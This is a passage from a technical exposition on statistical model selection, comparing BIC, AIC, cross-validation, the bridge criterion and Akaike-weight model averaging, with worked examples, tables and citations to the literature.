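m(y) = ∫ f(y₁ | θ) × … × f(yₙ | θ) w(θ) dθ.

A model's posterior probability is proportional to its marginal likelihood times its prior probability.

Laplace's method approximates this integral with the same second-order expansion that gave TIC. Near θ̂ the log-likelihood is about its maximum minus (n/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀJ(θ − θ̂). When n is large, the likelihood is negligible more than a few standard errors from θ̂, and within that small region the prior is nearly constant at w(θ̂). What remains is a Gaussian integral, which equals (2π/n)^(p/2) divided by the square root of the determinant |J|. On the −2 scale,

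−2 log m(y) ≈ −2 × maximised log-likelihood + p ln n + [ln|J| − p ln 2π − 2 ln w(θ̂)].

BIC keeps the first two terms and drops the bracket, which stays bounded as n grows. The ln n comes from the region around θ̂, whose width in each direction is proportional to 1/√n. The share of the prior inside that region therefore falls like n^(−p/2), and −2 times the logarithm of that is p ln n. In a singular model the corresponding share falls like n^(−λ), apart from logarithmic factors, where λ is the real log canonical threshold, so the penalty would have to be 2λ ln n.

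A bounded term can still be large. If a coefficient has a normal prior with variance s², the bracket contains ln s², so raising s² from 1 to 10,000 should add 9.2 per coefficient, twice the value of ln 100. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, give an example that agrees. They drew 100 observations from a straight line with intercept 1, slope 0.5 and a known noise variance of 1, then computed the marginal likelihood of three polynomial models. On the −2 scale the values are:

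| Prior variance s² of the coefficients (except the intercept) | Constant | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 317.6 | 311.1 | 312.2 |
| 1 | 317.6 | 312.5 | 315.6 |
| 10,000 | 317.6 | 321.6 | 333.9 |

Between the last two rows, the straight line's value rises by 9.1 and the quadratic's by 18.3. With the vaguest prior, the constant looks best, although the data came from a sloping line. Fong and Holmes cite this sensitivity to the prior as a reason approximations such as BIC are so widely used. BIC avoids it only by implicitly fixing the prior. The bracket is exactly zero for a normal prior centred at θ̂ with covariance J⁻¹, which carries about as much information as one observation.

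### Prediction error from the first observation on

Any joint density factors into conditional densities, so

log m(y) = log m(y₁) + log m(y₂ | y₁) + … + log m(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The log marginal likelihood is the sum of n out-of-sample log scores, each for a Bayesian forecast of one new observation given the earlier ones. The first forecast uses only the prior, and the last also uses n − 1 observations.

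Estimating the p parameters of a correct model from about t observations adds about p/t to the expected loss on the next one, by the derivation of TIC. The sum over t = 1, …, n is p ln n plus a bounded amount. The loss at θ* exceeds the in-sample loss at θ̂ by about p on average, which is also bounded. The accumulated loss therefore agrees with BIC up to terms that do not grow with n.

AIC estimates the error on n new observations when every prediction comes from a model fitted to n observations. BIC approximates the total error of n predictions, each from a model fitted only to the observations before it. Half of BIC's penalty of ln n per parameter accumulates in the first √n predictions, such as the first 10 of 100 or the first 100 of 10,000.

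The two errors can favour different models. Suppose an extra parameter, at its best value, lowers the expected loss by 0.03 per observation. Estimating it from t observations adds about 1/t to the expected loss on the next one, so the larger model predicts the next observation better once t passes 33. Its accumulated loss stays higher until 0.03n exceeds ln n, at about 170 observations. After 100 observations, the larger model is therefore better for future predictions, although the smaller one has a lower accumulated loss over the first 100.

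### Plug-in forecasts from a wrong model

The calculation above assumed a correct model. If the model is misspecified, the result depends on whether the forecasts average over the posterior or plug in a single estimate. We can compute the difference exactly for a normal model with unknown mean and variance fixed at 1. Suppose the true variance is v, so that trace(J⁻¹K) = v, and the prior is very vague.

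After t − 1 observations, the Bayesian forecast is a normal distribution centred on their average, with variance t/(t − 1). The forecast error has variance vt/(t − 1). Dividing this by the forecast variance gives v, the same as for the best-fitting mean, so the only extra loss is the log-variance term, ln(t/(t − 1)). From the second observation to the nth, these terms add up to exactly ln n, whatever v is. The plug-in forecast has the same centre but variance 1, so its extra loss is v/(t − 1), which adds up to about v ln n. With v = 4 and n = 100, the extra loss totals 4.6 for the Bayesian forecasts and 20.7 for the plug-in ones. With v = 0.25 and the same n, the plug-in total is 1.3.

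Grünwald and de Rooij, in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, proved that this holds for models with one parameter in the exponential family, a class that includes the Poisson and geometric distributions. On the −2 scale, the accumulated extra loss of plug-in forecasts is

(true variance / model variance) × ln n

plus a bounded term, where both variances are those of the statistic whose average gives the estimate. In these families the ratio is exactly J⁻¹K. For most standard families the theorem requires only that the data have a finite fourth moment. It also requires a small change to the estimator, which adds an invented observation at the start. Without it, a yes-or-no model that has seen a single 0 gives the next 1 a probability of zero and an infinite loss.

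With several parameters, the argument behind TIC suggests a penalty of trace(J⁻¹K) × ln n for plug-in forecasts, but the theorem does not cover that case. BIC's penalty stays at p ln n because K does not appear in Laplace's approximation. BIC therefore approximates the accumulated error of Bayesian forecasts, but it approximates that of plug-in forecasts only when the trace is close to p. This matters for rolling-origin evaluation of time series, which usually scores plug-in forecasts.

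Accumulated plug-in loss can also bias a choice between models of different shape. Suppose the candidates are a Poisson and a geometric distribution, both with mean 4. If the data are Poisson, the geometric model's variance is five times too large, and its extra loss grows like 0.2 ln n. If the data are geometric, the Poisson model's extra loss grows like 5 ln n. Both effects favour the geometric model. On Poisson data, the geometric model's loss from misfit grows in proportion to n and eventually outweighs this bias, but Grünwald and de Rooij found in experiments that the error rate fell more slowly with n than under Bayesian scoring.

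A better estimator does not solve the problem. Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010) proved in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* that any forecast confined to the model can do worse than ln n when the truth lies outside it. The only exception among the common families is the yes-or-no model, which contains every distribution on two outcomes and so cannot be wrong for independent data. They also constructed a forecast slightly outside the model that attains ln n and is about as easy to compute as the plug-in. In the normal example, the Bayesian forecast's slightly larger variance has the same effect.

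### Averaging over every held-out size

The marginal likelihood of independent observations is the same in whatever order we take them, so Fong and Holmes average the one-step factorisation of its log over all orderings. The term for step t is then the average log score of one observation predicted from t − 1 others chosen at random, which is leave-d-out cross-validation with d = n − t + 1. The log marginal likelihood is therefore exactly the sum of the average leave-d-out log scores per observation for d = 1, 2, …, n, all computed with Bayesian forecasts.

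*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) gives the same interpretation, with the number of held-out observations first drawn at random, and calls it odd to include validation sets as large as the whole dataset. The identity explains the effect of the prior in the polynomial example, because the d = n term scores forecasts made from the prior alone, and a tenth of the terms score forecasts that use, on average, less than 5% of the data.

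Fong and Holmes suggest setting aside some observations for training before scoring begins. When they trained on 10 of the 100 observations and scored the other 90, averaging over a million random splits, the straight line scored best even with s² = 10,000. Rescaled to 100 observations, the scores were 307.6 for the constant, 301.8 for the line and 304.6 for the quadratic. With 90 observations for training, the line's lead over the quadratic fell from 2.8 to 0.4. An unnecessary coefficient adds less prediction error when there are more training data, and AIC and BIC differ in how heavily they penalize such a coefficient.

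### The penalty implied by a held-out share

For linear regression we can work out the penalty that corresponds to one fixed held-out size. Suppose a correct model has q coefficients and noise variance σ². Its residual sum of squares averages (n − q)σ². A fit to n − d observations predicts a new one with squared error of about σ²(1 + q/(n − d)), if n − d is large compared with q. Over n predictions this exceeds the residual sum of squares by

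qσ² × [1 + n/(n − d)].

In the penalty 1 + n/(n − d), the 1 offsets the gain on the old data, as in AIC. The n/(n − d) is the loss on new data, which is larger than AIC's 1 because the fit used fewer observations. *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection* (Shao, 1997) shows that in large samples, leave-d-out cross-validation chooses among linear models as this penalty would.

With k folds, d is n/k and the penalty per parameter is 2 + 1/(k − 1). The table gives this penalty and the probability that an unnecessary coefficient enters the model in a large sample with normal errors. That probability depends on whether the analyst averages over all possible splits or uses one random partition into folds.

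| Held out each time | Penalty per parameter | Unnecessary coefficient accepted, all splits | Unnecessary coefficient accepted, one partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observation | 2 | 16% | 16% |
| A tenth | 2.11 | 15% | 18% |
| A fifth | 2.25 | 13% | 21% |
| Half | 3 | 8% | 33% |
| 72% | 4.57 | 3% | – |

Averaging 1 + n/t over training sizes t from 1 to n gives about ln n + 1.6. BIC's penalty per parameter is thus the average of the leave-d-out penalties over every held-out size, apart from a constant, as the identity of Fong and Holmes leads one to expect. We can also find the single held-out size that matches BIC. Setting 1 + n/(n − d) equal to ln n gives

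d = n × (1 − 1/(ln n − 1)),

which is 72 of 100 observations, 831 of 1,000 or 8,782 of 10,000.

The last column of the table runs the other way because one partition makes the penalty random. Take again standard normal data, with one model that estimates the mean and another that fixes it at 0. The first model's k-fold score minus the second's is exactly

(2 + 1/(k − 1)) × V − nȳ²,

where V is the sample variance of the k fold means divided by its expected value. V averages 1, but with two folds it depends on a single difference between two means and is often close to zero. In those samples there is almost no penalty, and two-fold cross-validation accepts the unnecessary mean more often than leave-one-out does. Averaging over many partitions brings V close to 1 and restores the nominal penalty.

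Zhang (1993), in *Model Selection Via Multifold Cross Validation*, studied leave-d-out and k-fold cross-validation for regressions in which predictors enter in a fixed order. Arlot and Celisse (2009) report in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* that the probability of choosing the true model with leave-d-out rises with the share of data held out. With k-fold, it rises with the number of folds but hardly changes beyond ten. The table's last two columns show the same pattern.

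### How much to hold out to find the smallest correct model

If the held-out share stays fixed as the sample grows, the penalty and the chance of accepting an unnecessary coefficient both stay constant. With BIC, that chance falls from 3% at n = 100 to 0.2% at n = 10,000, because ln n keeps growing. Shao (1993) showed in *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* that leave-one-out is not selection consistent and that holding out many more observations makes cross-validation consistent. For leave-d-out to be consistent, d/n must tend to 1, so that n/(n − d) grows without limit. The training part must still grow, and faster than the number of coefficients in the largest model.

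In a simulation in *Cross-Validation with Confidence* (2017), ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which holds out a fifth of the data at any sample size, did not pick the correct subset of five predictors more often as n increased. A modified procedure, which picks the smallest model that a test cannot distinguish from the best, always picked the correct subset once n reached 320.

Evaluating every leave-d-out split is impossible for large d, since there are about 5 × 10²⁴ ways to leave out 72 of 100 observations. Shao proposed using either a random sample of splits or a balanced design that holds out each observation equally often and each pair of observations equally often.

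In the 1997 paper, Shao tested leave-d-out with random splits on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 40 observations, 31 candidate regressions and a noise variance of 1. The matching formula gives d = 25, so each fit used 15 observations, and there were 80 random splits. When only the intercept and one predictor mattered, leave-one-out chose the right model in 48% of datasets, AIC in 57%, a penalty of ln n in 80% and leave-25-out in 93%. Leave-25-out did better than the ln n penalty it was meant to approximate, probably because 15 observations are too few for the large-sample formula. If the predictors were normally distributed, the penalty on the third coefficient would be about 5.2 instead of the nominal 3.7.

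The heavier penalty also sometimes excluded useful terms. When the true curve was a fourth-degree polynomial, leave-25-out chose a cubic in 9% of datasets, and the other methods never did.

Holding out nearly all the data is necessary only when the candidates are hard to tell apart, as two correct parametric models are. According to Yang's *Consistency of Cross Validation* (2008), if at least one of two regression procedures converges more slowly than a parametric model, training and test parts of similar size are enough, and sometimes the training part can be much larger. A heavier penalty may help find the smallest correct model without improving predictions.

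### Correcting for the smaller training sample

Smaller training samples also bias the raw score as an estimate of the error at n. With k folds, the summed score on the −2 scale is too high by about trace(J⁻¹K)/(k − 1), which for a correct model is p/9 with ten folds, p/4 with five and p with two. These are large-sample values. For least squares with ten coefficients, 100 observations and normally distributed predictors, the expected squared error summed over 100 new cases is 111σ². Ten-fold cross-validation overstates this by 1.4σ² on average, five-fold by 3.3σ², two-fold by 14σ² and leave-72-out by 48σ². (The bias is upwards only if the method improves with more data. Arlot and Celisse mention nearest-neighbour classification as a case where this can fail.)

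In 1989 Burman proposed a correction that needs only one extra fit, to the full data. Write θ̂₋ⱼ for the estimate without fold j, and L for the in-sample loss over all n observations. Then

corrected score = k-fold score + L(θ̂) − average over folds of L(θ̂₋ⱼ).

The correction subtracts the amount by which the fold estimates fit the full dataset worse than θ̂ does. By the expansion used for TIC, L(θ̂₋ⱼ) − L(θ̂) is about n(θ̂₋ⱼ − θ̂)ᵀJ(θ̂₋ⱼ − θ̂). The two estimates share most of their data, and the covariance of θ̂₋ⱼ − θ̂ is J⁻¹KJ⁻¹ times [1/(n − n/k) − 1/n]. The average of L(θ̂₋ⱼ) − L(θ̂) is therefore about trace(J⁻¹K)/(k − 1), the same as the bias. Burman proved that the corrected score is asymptotically unbiased for least squares in linear regression. Arlot and Celisse note that the corrected score equals the in-sample loss plus a penalty computed from the folds.

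For the normal mean with two folds, the correction changes the random penalty from 3V to 2V. This makes the score a better estimate of the error at sample size n, but also removes the extra penalty that distinguished two-fold cross-validation from AIC. An analyst who holds out a large part of the data to imitate BIC should therefore use the uncorrected score to choose the model, and a corrected score or a separate estimate to report its error.

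### The variance of k-fold scores

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) shows that, for stable methods, the correlations between held-out losses caused by shared training data add up to the same total, to leading order, for any number of folds. This is because every observation has the same weight in testing, and the same weight in training, however many folds there are. For these methods, it is therefore misleading to argue, as is common, that the leave-one-out average varies a lot between samples because its n training sets are nearly identical and its errors highly correlated.

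The variance of a cross-validation estimate has two parts: sampling variance, which comes from the random draw of the data, and split noise, which comes from the random assignment to folds. Repeating k-fold with R independent partitions divides the split noise by R and does not change the sampling variance. For k-fold, the split noise is normally of order 1/n², against 1/n for the sampling variance. Random train–test splits that do not form a partition test some observations more often than others, which adds noise of order 1/n unless the number of splits is large. Leave-one-out has no split noise, so it has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme if the sampling variance does not rise with the size of the training set.

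For the mean of normal data with variance 1, their expansion gives the variance of the average squared error as

2/n + [6 + 12/(k − 1) + 8/(k − 1)² + 2/(k − 1)³] / n².

With 100 observations, the standard deviation is 0.151 for two folds, 0.145 for five, and 0.144 for both ten folds and leave-one-out. Burman's older expansion for linear regression, which Arlot and Celisse reproduce, also has a leading term that does not depend on the number of folds, k, and a smaller term that falls as k rises. The number of folds therefore affects the bias much more than the variance.

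Leave-one-out can estimate prediction error poorly when the method is unstable. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, analyse a classifier that ignores the predictors and always outputs the more common label. Suppose 100 observations contain 50 of each label. Removing any observation leaves its label in the minority, so leave-one-out gets every case wrong and gives an error rate of 100%, when the true rate is about 50%. If the labels are equally likely, such ties occur in 8% of samples and alone contribute about 0.02 to leave-one-out's mean squared error, compared with a total of 0.0025 for a fixed rule tested on 100 new cases.

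Nachum and colleagues prove that three folds reduce the mean squared error for this classifier to order 1/n, and that for any classifier that minimises the training error, the worst-case mean squared error of k-fold is at least of order √k/n. For another learning rule, whose error depends strongly on the size of the training set, they find that many folds are best, so no value of k is best for every method. These results concern the error rate, which can jump when one observation is removed. The expansion of O'Connell and Speiser is the better guide for the log score of a smooth, regular model fitted to plenty of data, because that score changes gradually.

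The variance of a cross-validation estimate is hard to estimate from one dataset. The usual method divides the sample variance of the n held-out losses by n, which ignores the correlations between them. According to O'Connell and Speiser, this does not matter to leading order when the analyst fits and scores the model with the same smooth loss, as in maximum likelihood with the log score. It does matter if, for example, the analyst fits a logistic regression by maximum likelihood and scores it by squared error, unless the best fit is the same under both losses. Arlot and Celisse report a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution. In simulations in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025), two common estimators were sometimes far above the true variance and sometimes far below it.

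## Estimating error and choosing a model

AIC, TIC and leave-one-out cross-validation estimate out-of-sample error with little bias in large samples. But choosing between two models depends on the difference between their errors, and that difference can be small compared with the noise in its estimate. Zhang, Yang and Ding (2023), in *Information criteria for model selection*, warn that a reasonable estimate of prediction error therefore does not guarantee choosing the best model.

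### How often a needless parameter gets in

Suppose two nested models differ by one parameter, which the smaller model fixes at zero. Let t be the estimate of that parameter divided by its standard error, and let s be its true value divided by the same standard error. In large samples, t equals s plus a standard normal variable, and adding the parameter lowers −2 log-likelihood by about t². AIC keeps the parameter if t² exceeds 2, and BIC keeps it if t² exceeds ln n.

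If the parameter is unnecessary, s is 0 and t² has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. AIC then keeps the parameter in 15.7% of samples at any n. BIC keeps it in 4.8% of samples at n = 50, 3.2% at n = 100 and 0.9% at n = 1,000. A conventional 5% significance test keeps it when t² exceeds 3.84, which is about the same as BIC's threshold at n = 47.

AIC is more likely to include at least one needless predictor when there are more of them. If three needless predictors are unrelated to each other and the analyst considers every subset, AIC leaves out all three in about 0.843³, or 60%, of samples. With two needless predictors, it leaves out both in about 71% of samples, and with one, it leaves it out in about 84%. In Shao's simulation with 40 observations, AIC chose the smallest correct model in 57%, 68% and 79% of datasets when three, two and one of the predictors were needless.

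When needless parameters can only be added as a group, AIC adds them less often as the group grows. It accepts a group of five in 7.5% of samples and a group of ten in 2.9%, because the improvement in fit averages one unit per parameter and varies less, relative to that average, in a larger group. AIC's tendency to overfit is therefore mostly a problem when choosing among correct candidates that differ by a few parameters.

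Both criteria work less well when searching through many predictors. Out of 100 needless predictors that are unrelated to one another, AIC accepts about 16 on average. BIC accepts about 3 if its penalty per predictor is ln 100, and about 1 if it is ln 1,000. For such searches, Zhang and colleagues recommend an extra penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models of the same size.

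### What a wrong choice costs

To see how these choices affect prediction, measure the extra error on n new observations that comes from the disputed parameter. Always keeping it costs 1 on the −2 scale, the average loss from estimating one parameter. Always dropping it costs s². Selecting with a threshold c on the absolute t-value costs

s² × P(|Z + s| ≤ c) + E[Z²; |Z + s| > c],

where the second term is the average of Z² with samples that drop the parameter counted as zero. The threshold is √2 for AIC and √(ln n) for BIC.

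| s | Always keep | Always drop | AIC | BIC, n = 100 | BIC, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.64 | 2.73 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 1.27 | 2.34 | 5.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 1.04 | 1.35 | 3.27 |

At n = 100, BIC has the lower added prediction error when s is below about 0.95, and AIC has the lower added error above that. AIC's added error never exceeds about 1.65, while BIC's reaches about 2.8 when s is near 2.3. Selecting with AIC gives a lower error than always keeping the parameter only if s is below about 0.8, and for BIC the limit is about 0.9.

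AIC's disadvantage at s = 0 comes from variance rather than bias. The difference between the two models' AICs is correct on average, but its standard deviation is 1.4 at s = 0 and 2.4 at s = 1, so it often has the wrong sign. At n = 100, BIC replaces AIC's penalty of 2 with 4.6. This makes its estimate of the difference in error off by 2.6, but BIC makes better choices than AIC when the parameter is useless or nearly so.

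Significance tests have the same weakness as BIC. Yang (2007), in *Prediction/Estimation with Simple Linear Models*, found that the standard 5% test estimates poorly when the slope of a regression line is not obviously different from zero. The formula above gives an error of 2.4 for this test at s = 2.

Choosing the model with the best score also biases that score. When s = 0, the lower of the two AICs averages 0.26 less than the smaller model's AIC, but the selected model's actual error averages 0.57 more than the smaller model's. The selected model's AIC is therefore 0.83 too low on average, although each AIC is unbiased for a model fixed in advance. Dæhlen and colleagues describe a related problem with tuning parameters, such as the strength of a penalty. Analysts usually choose a tuning parameter by minimising an estimated error and then treat it as fixed, which tends to understate the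 variance of the coefficients.

### What happens as the sample grows

For a parameter that really differs from zero, the size of its true value relative to its standard error, s, grows like √n, so t² grows like n and eventually exceeds ln n by a wide margin. If the true coefficient is 0.2 and its standard error is 1/√n, the expected squared error under BIC, in units of the squared standard error, is 2.7 at n = 100, 1.7 at n = 400 and 1.0 at n = 1,600. The chance of accepting a needless parameter also tends to zero, so BIC is selection consistent, meaning that it chooses the smallest correct candidate with probability tending to one. A criterion can be selection consistent with a penalty that grows much more slowly than ln n. In 1979 Hannan and Quinn proposed 2c × ln ln n per parameter, with c slightly above 1, for choosing how many past values to use in predicting a time series.

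A model selection method is asymptotically efficient if the ratio of its chosen model's prediction error to the best candidate's tends to one as the sample grows. Researchers first subtract from both errors the noise that no model could predict, because otherwise almost any method would meet this standard. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) gives the example of an autoregression, which predicts each value of a series from the previous ones. If the true model uses two past values, a model that uses three has nearly the same total error in a large sample, but after the noise is subtracted, the true model's error is only two-thirds of the larger model's.

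If a candidate model is correct and has a fixed number of parameters, any selection-consistent criterion is efficient. In that case, AIC is efficient only if there is exactly one such candidate.

If no candidate is exactly right, AIC has the advantage over BIC. Suppose the misfit of a regression with d coefficients falls like 1/d², and estimating the coefficients adds dσ² to the summed squared error. On average, AIC, like Mallows's Cp, reproduces the sum of these two terms up to a constant. BIC replaces the correct σ² per coefficient with (ln n − 1)σ², so it chooses too few coefficients. If we ignore sampling noise, the sum for BIC's choice exceeds its minimum by 22% at n = 100, 46% at n = 1,000 and 111% at n = 1,000,000.

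Shibata proved in 1980 that AIC is efficient for autoregressions when the true order is infinite, and in 1981 proved a similar result for regression with normal errors. In 1987 Li extended the regression result to Mallows's Cp and leave-one-out cross-validation without assuming normality. The main condition is that the summed error of every wrong candidate grows without limit. The product of the random errors and the misfit also adds noise to the comparison between candidates, but this noise grows only like the square root of the misfit. Its standard deviation is 20% of the summed misfit when that misfit is 100σ², and 2% when it is 10,000σ².

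Shao combined these results for linear models in the 1997 paper. AIC, Cp and leave-one-out are efficient when no correct candidate of fixed size exists, though leave-one-out also requires every leverage to tend to zero. Criteria whose penalty per parameter grows without limit are efficient when there is such a candidate. Constant penalties above 2, including those implied by k-fold cross-validation, are a compromise and not fully efficient in either case. Ding and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer AIC or TIC to k-fold for prediction. But in the 1/d² example, the excess error is only 0.1% above the minimum with the penalty of ten-fold cross-validation, and 6% with that of two-fold.

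The size of the correct model can also grow with the data. Shao discusses an example, analysed by Stone in 1979, in which the data come in groups and the candidates are a model with a separate mean for each group and a model with a single mean. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of 5 observations and the variance between the true group means is half the noise variance. Using a single mean adds about 2,500σ² to the summed squared error, while estimating the 999 extra means adds only 999σ². Separate means lower the in-sample squared error by about 3,500σ². AIC requires a reduction of 1,998σ², so it correctly chooses separate means, but BIC requires about 8,500σ² and almost always chooses the single mean. If the number of groups keeps growing while their size stays fixed, the probability that BIC wrongly chooses the single mean tends to one.

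*Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes pairs of regression models in which the larger model predicts an independent copy of the data better, but the ratio of their likelihoods stays bounded. BIC therefore chooses the smaller model with probability tending to one.

At a given sample size, whether the candidates include a correct model matters less than whether there are enough data to estimate it accurately. *Model Selection Techniques* simulated an autoregression on ten past values and included the true model among the candidates. The true model predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations, but a different model did with 100 or 500, because estimating all ten coefficients added too much error. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues reject the common advice to use AIC for prediction and BIC for explanation. BIC can predict better when a few strong effects stand out, even if every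 candidate is wrong. AIC can be more useful for explanation in exploratory studies, when researchers want to avoid missing weak effects.

### Why one selector cannot have both strengths

The table suggests a conflict between rejecting useless parameters and keeping useful ones. BIC's threshold must keep rising to reject a useless parameter with near certainty, but as it rises, BIC also rejects larger useful parameters. *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* (Yang, 2005) proves that every selection-consistent method has this problem.

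The theorem concerns minimax-rate optimality. A method is minimax-rate optimal if its largest average error, over all possible coefficient values, shrinks as fast as the best achievable worst case. With two nested regressions the best rate is 1/n, so the largest value of the error in the table, which is scaled by n, must stay bounded as n grows. AIC meets this standard because its scaled error is at most 1.65 at any sample size. BIC's largest scaled error grows with n, from about 2.8 at n = 100 to 5.2 at n = 10,000 and 7.7 at a million.

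Song (2020), in *The AIC-BIC dilemma*, sets out Yang's proof step by step. It treats the choice between the two models as a hypothesis test:

1. A consistent selector accepts a needless parameter with probability tending to zero.
2. Among all tests with the same probability of a false acceptance, the one that misses a positive coefficient least often accepts the parameter when t exceeds some threshold d. For the false acceptances to disappear, d must grow without limit.
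3. Now let the true coefficient be d/2 standard errors. The test misses it unless Z exceeds d/2, so the probability of a miss tends to one.
4. Each miss costs s², which is d²/4 and grows without limit. Any other consistent selector misses such a coefficient at least as often.

*Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination* (Yang, 2008), a later summary of the theory, reports that if the probability of a false acceptance falls like q, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to −ln q. For BIC, q is roughly 1/√n, so the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to ln n.

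Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, argue that Yang's theorem depends on pathological parameter values. In his proof, the coefficient changes with n to stay many standard errors from zero but below the selection threshold. If it were 1.1 times the threshold, for example, the same test would eventually detect it almost every time. Casella and Consonni would consider only coefficients that stay a fixed number of standard errors from zero, for which a consistent selector's risk multiplied by n stays bounded.

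This preserves the rate, but the added error can still be large. A consistent selector eventually drops any parameter that stays a fixed s standard errors from zero, so the squared error of its estimate tends to s² times the squared standard error, or 9 times at s = 3 and 100 times at s = 10. A real coefficient doesn't change with n, but an analyst with one dataset doesn't know how many standard errors it is from zero, and BIC at n = 10,000 does badly when that number is between about 2 and 4. A better defence of BIC is that these coefficients are tiny in large samples. At n = 10,000, the worst case adds about 0.0005σ² to the squared error of each prediction, compared with 0.0001σ² from always keeping the parameter.

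Zhang and colleagues recommend AIC to anyone who needs protection against the worst case. In the two-model problem, AIC's risk is never more than about 0.57 above BIC's, while BIC's risk can exceed AIC's by an arbitrarily large amount.

Yang's theorem does not rule out a method that is efficient for every fixed true distribution, whether or not any candidate model is correct. Efficiency is defined as n grows with the true distribution held fixed, so the sample size needed for the method to do well can depend on that distribution. Minimax-rate optimality instead requires one bound that holds for all true distributions at each n.

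### Letting the data choose between AIC and BIC

Several methods achieve this weaker goal, at least in theory. Ing's 2007 method for autoregressions applies a BIC-like criterion to the full series and to a much shorter part of it. If the criterion chooses the same model both times, a correct small model probably exists and the method keeps that choice. Otherwise it uses AIC. Liu and Yang's *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) instead computes an index from the data. As n grows, the index tends to infinity if a candidate is correct and to one if none is, so a large value favors BIC and a value near one favors AIC.

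Cross-validation can choose between AIC and BIC without a special index. The analyst applies both criteria to a training part of the data, scores the two selected models on the rest, repeats this over many splits, and then applies the winning criterion to all the data. According to Zhang and colleagues, Zhang and Yang proved in 2015 that this is efficient in both cases for regressions on orthogonal predictors, provided that the training share of the data shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

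Yang's 2008 summary gives an example of why such a small training part helps. The choice was between two linear classifiers, one of which included a useless third predictor. With 30 observations for training and 70 for testing, cross-validation chose the better classifier in 83.5% of simulations. Adding 800 observations, split equally between training and testing, lowered this to 77.2%, because more training data made the two classifiers more alike and the larger test part was not enough to compensate. When 90% of the 900 observations went to testing, the figure rose to 97.6%.

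The bridge criterion builds the adaptation into the penalty. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2015), in *Bridging AIC and BIC*, proposed it for autoregressions. A later form, which Zhang and colleagues give, is

BC = −2 × maximised log-likelihood + n^(2/3) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/p),

minimised over candidates no larger than the one AIC selects. The kth parameter adds n^(2/3)/k to the penalty. At n = 1,000 the third parameter adds 33, the fourteenth adds about 7, close to BIC's 6.9, and the fiftieth adds 2, the same as AIC. If a small model is correct, the heavy early penalties prevent overfitting. If no candidate is correct, the best model grows with n into the range where the penalties are light. The size limit is necessary because beyond the hundredth parameter the added penalty is less than 1, which is the average improvement in fit from a needless parameter.

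Zhang and colleagues call BC the only information criterion known to be efficient both when a candidate is correct and when none is. But BC is also selection consistent, so by Yang's theorem its worst-case risk must grow without limit. In small models this happens quickly. Suppose the third parameter is the last nonzero one. At n = 1,000, BC keeps it only if its absolute t-value exceeds about 5.8, compared with 2.6 for BIC. If the parameter's true value is 5 standard errors, BC's risk is about 20, while BIC's worst-case risk at that sample size is about 4.

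In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008), van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij let forecasts switch from one model to another as data accumulate. A small model's better early forecasts then do not delay the choice of a larger one, as they can with the marginal likelihood. They prove that the method is both consistent and minimax optimal for some classes of distributions. By Yang's theorem, these classes cannot include the larger of two nested regressions.

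### Averaging instead of choosing

In all these methods, a small change in the data can replace one model with another. With AIC, the estimated coefficient jumps from zero to its full value when the absolute t-value passes 1.41. Model averaging removes the jump by combining the predictions of all the candidates. Hansen (2007) traces the best-known weights to Buckland, Burnham and Augustin's work of 1997 and to Burnham and Anderson's 2002 book. These are the Akaike weights,

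wₘ = exp(−Δₘ/2) / Σ exp(−Δⱼ/2),

where Δₘ is the AIC of model m minus the lowest AIC, and the sum runs over all the candidates. Three models with AICs of 100, 102 and 104 have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The same formula with BIC in place of AIC gives approximate posterior probabilities for models that were equally probable beforehand.

In the two-model problem, the larger model's Akaike weight is 0.27 at t = 0, 0.5 at t = 1.41, 0.73 at t = 2 and 0.97 at t = 3. Averaging therefore shrinks the disputed coefficient, strongly when t is small and hardly at all when it is large. The costs, found by numerical integration, are:

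| s | Choosing by AIC | Averaging with Akaike weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.19 |

Averaging does better than selection when s is below about 2.4 and slightly worse above that. Its worst-case error is about 1.55, compared with 1.65 for selection. In a comment published with Shao's 1997 paper, Rudolf Beran similarly says that methods that taper the least squares estimates towards zero generally have a lower worst-case error than selectors with a penalty of 2 or a growing penalty.

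The gain could be larger if we knew s. A fixed weight w on the larger model gives an expected excess error of w² + (1 − w)²s², which is lowest at w = s²/(1 + s²). At s = 1 the two models predict equally well, and an equal average has an excess error of 0.5, half that of either model. At s = 2 the best weight is 0.8 and the excess error is 0.8. Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, study such combinations for economic forecasts, where simple autoregressions often beat models that use more information. In practice the analyst must estimate the weight from the same noisy t-value, which is why Akaike weights achieve only part of the possible gain.

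The 2008 summary extends Yang's theorem to combined models, including Bayesian averages, so averaging with weights that concentrate on the smallest correct model as n grows also has unbounded worst-case risk. Yang argues that averaging doesn't always beat selection. It helps most when the candidates are few and have different biases that partly cancel, or when the data can't distinguish them. When one model is clearly better than the others, averaging can only add error by giving weight to the rest.

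## Time series

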